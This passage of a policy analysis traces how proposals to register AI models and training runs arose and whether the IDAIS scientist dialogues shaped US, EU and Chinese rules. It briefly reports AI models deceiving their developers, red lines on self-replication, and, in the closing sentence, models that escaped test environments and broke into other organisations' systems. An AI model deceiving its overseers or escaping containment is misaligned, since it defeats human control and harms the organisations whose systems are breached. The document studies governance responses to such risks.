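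A moving threshold can stop covering models that criminals could misuse just as easily as before. Once Grok 4 had reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have risen to 5 × 10^25, and a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, and for Grok 4 the only public figure is an outside estimate.

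A capability threshold would avoid the problem with efficient models, because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. The London statement took this approach to cyberattacks. But test results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a question can significantly alter a model's score. A low score on a well-designed test of dangerous abilities is good evidence that a model is safe in that respect, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is dangerous, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a beginner make a weapon.

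Tests also come too late to give notice of training. The Commission therefore does better by combining a compute threshold with a power to designate capable models than it would with either alone. It can learn about the largest runs early through the threshold, and later designate an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3.

### Registering the developer

A government could instead attach duties to the developer rather than to each model. OpenAI apparently used a smaller final training run for GPT-5, but its total spending on compute for research and training was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a threshold based on a company's yearly compute would have covered OpenAI, while a threshold for single runs might not have.

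New York and California base their rules only partly on company size. Their heavier duties depend on annual revenue, but they apply only if a company has trained, or intends to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both fall below that threshold. Judging by these models alone, neither law would cover DeepSeek or Meta, despite Meta's large revenue. A developer that keeps each run below the threshold is not covered, no matter how many models it trains.

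Revenue alone would be a poor replacement because it would include supermarkets and oil companies but miss a well-funded AI company with few customers. A company's total use of AI chips would be a better measure, and owners of large clusters already know how many chips they have. Chip counts would also include compute used for experiments and parent models, which the EU's count for a single model can exclude. However, they would also cover cloud companies that only rent out their computers, so the law would have to distinguish between owning chips and using them to develop models.

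Once a company qualified, it could list its few largest training runs each quarter, whatever their size. Officials would then see a run like GPT-5's without having to guess the right threshold. New York's register does not require such a list.

This approach is unlikely to find a small, secretive developer. Companies could also avoid it by splitting their work between subsidiaries, unless the law counted related companies together. It works best while only a few companies do frontier training, and Belfield expected that regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies.

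### Sharing records between governments

No government is publicly known to share its records of AI models or training runs with another. Allies may do so in secret, but none of the schemes compared here was designed for that. The US order relied on a law that keeps companies' answers confidential, and the Commission treats the notices it receives as confidential too. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised details only to trusted parties such as their "respective home governments".

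China's lists of filed services are public, so foreign officials can read them without an agreement. The lists show which services exist and who provides them, but not how much compute was used to train the models. Officials might learn even less from the EU's public list of models.

The records would be hard to combine even if governments agreed to exchange them. A Chinese official might hold a filing number, test questions and a description of the training data for DeepSeek-V3, but no compute figure. An official in Brussels might hold a compute estimate for Grok 4 and the method of calculation, but no description of the data. Neither official could tell from these records which model was more powerful or whether a new run had begun.

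The nearest existing body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2024, Belfield listed its members as the UK, the US, the EU's AI Office and eight other countries, not including China. He proposed that the network begin with joint tests of frontier models and grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would check whether each country was enforcing its rules. To persuade countries to join, he would allow only those with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a similar network would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development.

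Both plans would go well beyond exchanging records. A smaller agreement could start with states declaring the developer's name, expected compute and planned dates for each large run, much like the declarations of significant training runs that the Venice signatories imagined. Another state could more easily check a declaration if it also knew where the computers were, but someone might use the location to plan an attack. Where that is a danger, Belfield would have companies give full details only to trusted parties such as their own governments.

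## Did the dialogues start these ideas or repeat them?

Since October 2023, governments have adopted or proposed several measures that resemble requests in the IDAIS statements. A resemblance does not show that anyone acted on the statements. The dialogues could have contributed to the idea of registration in any of three ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Incubation: the idea began in the dialogues. It should appear in an IDAIS statement before it appears elsewhere, and the drafters of later laws should cite the statement or reuse its wording.
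- Echo: the signatories repeated an idea that was already in print or in law. Earlier documents should contain it, and the signatories should have had some way of knowing about them.
- Carriage: the signatories brought an existing idea to people who had not taken it up, above all Chinese experts and officials. These people should start using it after the dialogues, and no other source should explain the change equally well.

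Echo and carriage are compatible, because an idea that is familiar in Washington may be new in Beijing.

### The order of events

| Date | Proposals and statements | Government measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | | China's algorithm filing rules take effect |
| 2022 | Whittlestone and colleagues propose monitoring that increases with compute | |
| March 2023 | Shavit designs a way to check training runs | |
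| April 2023 | The Future of Life Institute proposes risk assessments before access to large amounts of compute | |
| May 2023 | Altman suggests licensing or registration to the US Senate | |
| June 2023 | | European Parliament votes for a database of foundation models |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation*; national register proposed by Hadfield and colleagues | |
| August 2023 | | China's rules for generative AI services take effect |
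| October 2023 | Scientists meet at Ditchley Park; Oxford statement (31 October) | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (30 October) |
| December 2023 | | EU negotiators agree on the 10^25 FLOP threshold |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | |
| May 2024 | Joint paper in *Science* | |
| September 2024 | Venice statement | US proposes quarterly notices; Chinese standards committee TC260 recommends registration above a threshold |
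| January 2025 | | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | |
| August 2025 | | EU notification duty begins |
| March 2026 | | New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act |
| April 2026 | London statement | |

These dates rule out the dialogues as the source of the general idea of registration. By the time the scientists met at Ditchley Park, Chinese companies had been filing algorithms for a year and a half, and at least two groups of Western researchers had proposed registering models or reporting training runs. The European Parliament had voted for its database four months before the meeting.

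The Ditchley meeting took place only a few weeks before Biden signed the US order, and its statement contained no compute figures, so it is very unlikely that officials based the order's detailed thresholds for models and computing clusters on it. A participant could still have taken the scientists' conclusions to Washington in time. FAR.AI's announcement of the dialogue, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), has the same date as the order, 30 October, and states that one purpose of the meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

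Going by the dates, the dialogues could more easily have influenced the EU, where negotiators agreed on a compute threshold about five weeks after the Oxford statement. But the signatories had asked for a capability threshold. They had also asked for registration, which the EU was moving away from. The final Act dropped Parliament's plan for a database of foundation models.

The scientists most likely got the idea of registering training runs from government. Biden's order already required companies to report planned training, and the Commerce Department had sent its first survey by the end of January 2024. The Beijing signatories asked for registration that March, and may have been asking other countries to copy what the United States had just done.

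### Tracing the wording

Words such as "registration" and "threshold" are poor evidence of influence, because they were common in writing about AI regulation in 2023. Unusual requests are better evidence. If one had appeared in a later law, the statement containing it would be a plausible source.

| Request | Statement | Earlier appearance | Match in later US, EU or Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
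| Register open-source copies and derivatives | Oxford | No close match in the best-known proposals of 2023 | Partial: EU rules cover heavily modified models |
| Register training runs | Beijing | British proposal of 2023; US order | US quarterly notices, which continued the order |
| Make market access depend on an international audit of each country's rules | Beijing; Venice in weaker form | Proposal of August 2023 | None |
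| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Oxford and Beijing | Paper by some of the same scientists, October 2023 | None |
| Verify states' declarations of training runs | Venice | Shavit's inspection scheme, in part | None |

Of the dialogues' proposals, the request on open-source copies is the most likely to be original, at least in its breadth. EU officials considered the same problem and reached nearly the opposite answer for unmodified copies. The closest EU rule covers only heavily modified models and does not treat a website that only hosts a copy as a provider.

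No government has adopted the audit of national rules that the IDAIS signatories in Beijing wanted. The Commission judges a company's own conduct, not the rules of its home country. This request was not new either. In August 2023, Robert Trager of Oxford University, who later signed in Beijing, co-wrote a proposal for an international body to certify countries' AI rules, with trade restrictions for countries that failed.

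If a law had required developers to set their safety budget at exactly one third, the scientists would have had a strong claim to be its source, because nobody would arrive at that figure by accident.

A closer match in American law is New York's rule on reporting models that deceive their developers, which shares an idea with the Beijing red line on deception. But the two texts have hardly any words in common, and legislators had nearer sources. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that by 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves reported deceptive behaviour in their models.

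A similar pair dates from 2026. The scientists in London asked developers to give "early access to validated defenders" before releasing models with advanced cyberattack abilities, and about six weeks later Trump set up his voluntary early-access scheme. The cybersecurity abilities of newly released models had just become clear, which gave the scientists and the White House the same reason to act, so the timing alone doesn't show that the scientists influenced the scheme. The scheme also lacks the legal force that the scientists wanted.

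By contrast, the Oxford statement's wording closely resembles that of an earlier text. In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that the public and government leaders "lack sufficient visibility" into AI models. In October, the Oxford signatories wanted registration to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". *Frontier AI Regulation* had also used "visibility" for this purpose. The Oxford clause covers the "creation, sale or use" of models, and Hadfield and colleagues had proposed a ban on deploying or using unregistered ones. These are ordinary words, and the overlap would mean little if the two groups had not had a member in common.

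### Who was in the room

Gillian Hadfield signed the Oxford statement three months after she co-wrote the proposal for a national register, and she also signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She and Trager co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with others. Max Tegmark, another Oxford signatory, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published its own proposals in April. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Hadfield's co-author, signed in Venice. At least one of them probably mentioned their own proposals, but the organisers have not published a record of who suggested which clause.

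This is strong evidence that the dialogues repeated these ideas rather than started them. The signatories' links to governments are much harder to interpret, because access is different from influence. Signatories have access if they can put an idea to an official, but they have influence only if they also get that official to do something the official would not otherwise have done.

Several Oxford signatories had access to policymakers. Ed Felten of Princeton University had been deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. Sana Khareghani had led the British government's Office for AI, and Karine Perset worked on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The organisers do not report that any of them took the statement to a government. Felten's case matters most because of the timing of the US order, but nothing in the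 order suggests that he or the dialogue influenced it.

Yoshua Bengio contributed directly to European regulation by helping to draft the code of practice. But the drafting began after the Act had set the notification duty and the threshold, and he took part as an independent expert. His role shows that governments listen to some signatories of IDAIS statements, but he would probably have had the same role without the dialogues.

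Sebastian Hallensleben signed in Venice in September 2024, a month after the EU AI Act entered into force, so he could not have taken ideas from Venice into the Act. He could have taken them into European technical standards for AI, since he then chaired the committee that writes them, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, according to the IDAIS list of signatories.

Some of the Chinese signatories have better access to government than any of the Western ones. Xue Lan and Fu Ying both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, who signed the first three statements in the series, sits on a national committee on AI governance. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, so these links could be more valuable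 than similar ones in the West.

Two signatories in Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that tests models, advises on policy and helps set standards. This work is close to regulation, but the two signed in July 2025, when registration was no longer among the main requests, and the Cyberspace Administration, not CAICT, runs the filing system.

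CAICT also promotes voluntary safety commitments for Chinese developers. Concordia AI reports that a new version came out at the World AI Conference, which began the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international exchanges on safety. These promises fit the spirit of the dialogue, but CAICT must have prepared the text beforehand. The commitments Concordia AI lists do not include registering models or training runs.

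### What participants and officials say

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners, has made the most direct claim of influence. The organisers' report on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, quotes him calling the statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments" in writing policies and regulations, "including China". Zhang knows many Chinese officials and may well have heard this from some of them. But he helped found the dialogues, and he names no law, policy or official.

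He was speaking in September 2024, so he cannot have meant the three sets of Chinese filing rules, which had all taken effect before the Oxford statement. One possibility is the Communist Party's July 2024 decision to establish a system for supervising AI safety. Singer and colleagues note that the official explanation of that decision mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which are not the dangers on the Beijing list. The other possibility, TC260's framework, fits better and came out in the same month as the Venice statement.

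The organisers' report that officials "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing is also ambiguous. IDAIS says the scientists presented the red lines and discussed existential risks and international cooperation, but does not say they discussed registration. An official could be enthusiastic about a ban on AI systems that copy themselves and have no view on whether companies should register their training runs. Hosts also tend to be polite to distinguished visitors, and the only published description of the officials' reaction comes from the visitors' side.

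In Venice, the scientists presented their statement "directly to the policymakers", according to the press release *Western and Chinese scientists* (IDAIS, 2024). The only policymaker it names is Mary Robinson, who left the Irish presidency in 1997. Former leaders can lobby their successors but cannot introduce a register themselves.

The official accounts available for some related meetings are cautious. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and one of China's 24 most senior leaders, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI's summary of the official accounts, Chen spoke of combining development with safety, and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Neither account specifies which risks Hinton raised. The accounts confirm that leading scientists met very senior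 officials, but they don't indicate what the meetings achieved.

A bill, consultation paper or set of regulator's notes that cited one of the statements would be better evidence than any of this. Zhang gave no such citation, and neither do the organisers' accounts. MIRI's collection of Chinese statements on AI, which runs to July 2026, includes none that mentions the dialogues, but it is a three-page selection for an American audience. Governments produce vast numbers of drafts, comments and minutes in several languages, and only a thorough search could show that none of them cites the statements. The lack of a known citation therefore counts only slightly against Zhang's claim.

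### Did the idea travel to China?

The most plausible of the three hypotheses that would give the dialogues some credit is that they carried these ideas to China, but Chinese experts had heard of the dangers before the meeting at Ditchley Park. Leading Chinese scientists began raising concerns about the safety of frontier AI around 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). MIRI reports that Zeng Yi signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The institute published its recommendations on compute three weeks later, so he had at least one way to learn about such ideas outside the dialogues.

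An official list of AI systems was not a new idea in China either, but the signatories could have added a different reason for keeping one. Singer and colleagues find that Chinese regulators wrote their rules of 2021 to 2023 mainly to control online content, so a register based on compute or dangerous capabilities would have been a real change.

The Chinese text of the Oxford statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published beside the English, gives this reading some support. Its word for the compulsory registration is *zhuce*, a general term, rather than *bei'an*, the word for the existing filing procedure. A Chinese official would probably have read it as a request for something new. The Chinese text is also stricter than the English in one place. It adds that developers must satisfy regulators about the red lines to get their approval, which makes the resemblance to a licence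 explicit.

The TC260 framework of September 2024 is the best evidence that the idea took hold. It came six months after the Beijing statement, also combines compute with capability, and lists similar dangers. Some of the Beijing signatories also advised the Chinese government.

All this is consistent with the dialogue having carried these ideas to the committee, but other sources could have had the same effect. By September 2024, the committee could have read about compute thresholds in the US order or the EU's AI Act, and Chinese legal scholars were drafting laws with similar triggers. The framework also omits the more unusual parts of the Beijing text, those on training runs and the international audit. If the committee had copied one of those, the evidence for the dialogue's influence would be much stronger. The dialogue may have been one of several influences on the framework, but nobody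 outside the committee can say how large its influence was.

The idea of red lines seems to have spread further than the idea of registration. At a conference in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggested yellow and red lines for AI safety. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework for developers, with early warning indicators and red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. The Beijing signatories had listed similar dangers, and the Venice signatories, who included two researchers from the laboratory, had proposed "early-warning thresholds". Western developers used comparable thresholds too, so the dialogues were not the only possible source. Still, people from the laboratory took part in the dialogues and then used very similar concepts, so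 there is better evidence that the dialogues passed on the idea of red lines than that they passed on registration. The framework is voluntary and not a government register.

Similar wording does not prove that a phrase came from the dialogues. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which resembles the Beijing red lines. China's science ministry had published the same phrase in its ethical norms for AI in 2021, two years before the first dialogue. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that produced those norms, so if he influenced Xi's language at all, he may have done so independently of IDAIS.

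The Oxford signatories called AI safety a "global public good". Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper on the same theme in July 2024, and the Venice signatories put the phrase in the title of their statement that September. The phrase clearly moved between the dialogues and Chinese academic institutions, but it is harder to say in which direction. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called AI itself, rather than AI safety, an "international public good". That is an argument for giving more countries access to the technology, whereas the scientists had argued for public spending on safety.

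Independent research suggests the dialogues played a modest role. Singer and colleagues studied how China came to set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They trace the association's international origins to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes. They treat the Oxford statement as one of several earlier signs that Chinese experts took the risks seriously. But they suggest that the experts behind the association, some of whom also sign IDAIS statements, may be influencing Xi's thinking.

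These authors have some connections to the dialogues. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published their paper, and Oliver Guest had written a guide to such dialogues with Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. If anything, these connections would have made them more likely to credit IDAIS, which makes their emphasis on Bletchley more credible.

They also found that the association had not yet led to substantial domestic rules on frontier AI, such as rigorous safety tests of Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* similarly judges that the Beijing Academy of AI, which has been closely involved in the dialogues, has probably contributed most to AI safety by promoting international cooperation.

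A year later, China's leaders were at least using some of the scientists' vocabulary. Xi made his first known reference to losing control of AI in a July 2026 speech, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But DigiChina's contributor doubts that Xi meant what the international safety community means by it, citing a party essay from the day before that defined human control broadly enough to include preserving human judgement. A leader with that concern might support many policies other than a register of training runs.

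### Influence behind closed doors

Track II meetings are private so that participants can speak freely. An official who changes their mind after one has no reason to record it, and a Chinese official may have good reasons not to credit foreigners. A search for citations and shared wording could therefore miss the main effect of the dialogues. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings, for example, are so vague that even a detailed conversation about registration would have left no public trace.

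If this objection is right, the dialogues may still have carried ideas to governments. A Beijing signatory could have explained compute thresholds to a member of TC260 over dinner, and the published evidence would look the same. The dialogues may also have helped American officials who already favoured reporting rules. Critics often argue that China would never accept similar limits, so the rules may have become easier to defend once prominent Chinese scientists had asked for registration too.

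The dialogues' confidential talks cannot have produced the main proposals for registration. Those proposals were in print by July 2023, and the participants first met that October.

The objection also does little to distinguish IDAIS from its rivals. Chinese scientists met foreign experts and their own officials at Bletchley, at the World AI Conference and in several other dialogues. In April 2025, the academic Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on AI. He later warned publicly that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, yet he signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. If China were to create a register for dangerous models, he would have as good a claim to the credit as many of the signatories.

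Because of the secrecy, the dialogues would leave few documents whether officials acted on them or did nothing. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call such meetings "a promising way" to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They published this on the same day as the Oxford statement, so it is a forecast. They also believed in the method, and one of them helped run the dialogue. To confirm that a dialogue shaped a registration rule, someone would need early drafts of the rule from before and after a meeting, or an official willing to say what changed his or her mind.

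### Why the request faded

The signatories last asked for registration in September 2024. If the idea had originated in the dialogues, they might have defended it for longer, but there are three other explanations for why they stopped.

One possibility is that governments had already done what the scientists wanted, but by the London meeting in April 2026 they had done only part of it. The EU's notification duty had been in force for eight months, and New York's governor had just signed the final version of the RAISE Act. But the United States had no federal duty to report training runs, and China's filing rules still took no account of compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also points out that American, European and Chinese measures rely on developers to report on themselves, and that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. The London signatories themselves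 described current safeguards on AI models as far from adequate.

Another explanation is the change of government in Washington. Trump revoked Biden's order four months after the Venice statement, and the scientists' next statement apparently left registration out. The signatories also knew they had little support in Washington. When more than 200 public figures, including Hinton, Bengio and Zhang, called for international red lines in September 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged that American opposition would probably prevent concrete results.

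The signatories do not seem to have avoided requests that Trump would reject, however. His administration was unlikely to welcome the international body they proposed in Shanghai or the "legal compact" they proposed in London, just as it was unlikely to welcome a register. Politics may instead have affected their choice of subject. The London statement is about terrorists, criminals and lone attackers, whom the American and Chinese governments both fear, and it gives those two countries a particular responsibility for coordination.

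The texts best support the explanation that the scientists' concerns had changed. Venice was about how to enforce the red lines, so registration was an obvious topic. Shanghai was about deception, and London was about imminent attacks. Hadfield, the best-known supporter of a register, had argued for one since July 2023 and also signed in Shanghai, so the request must have disappeared for some reason other than her leaving.

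The same change is visible outside the dialogues. The September 2025 call was for red lines by the end of 2026. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed a letter calling for a registry of incidents and for standards to keep dangerous models isolated from outside networks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). By then, models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and any register would have listed the companies responsible.
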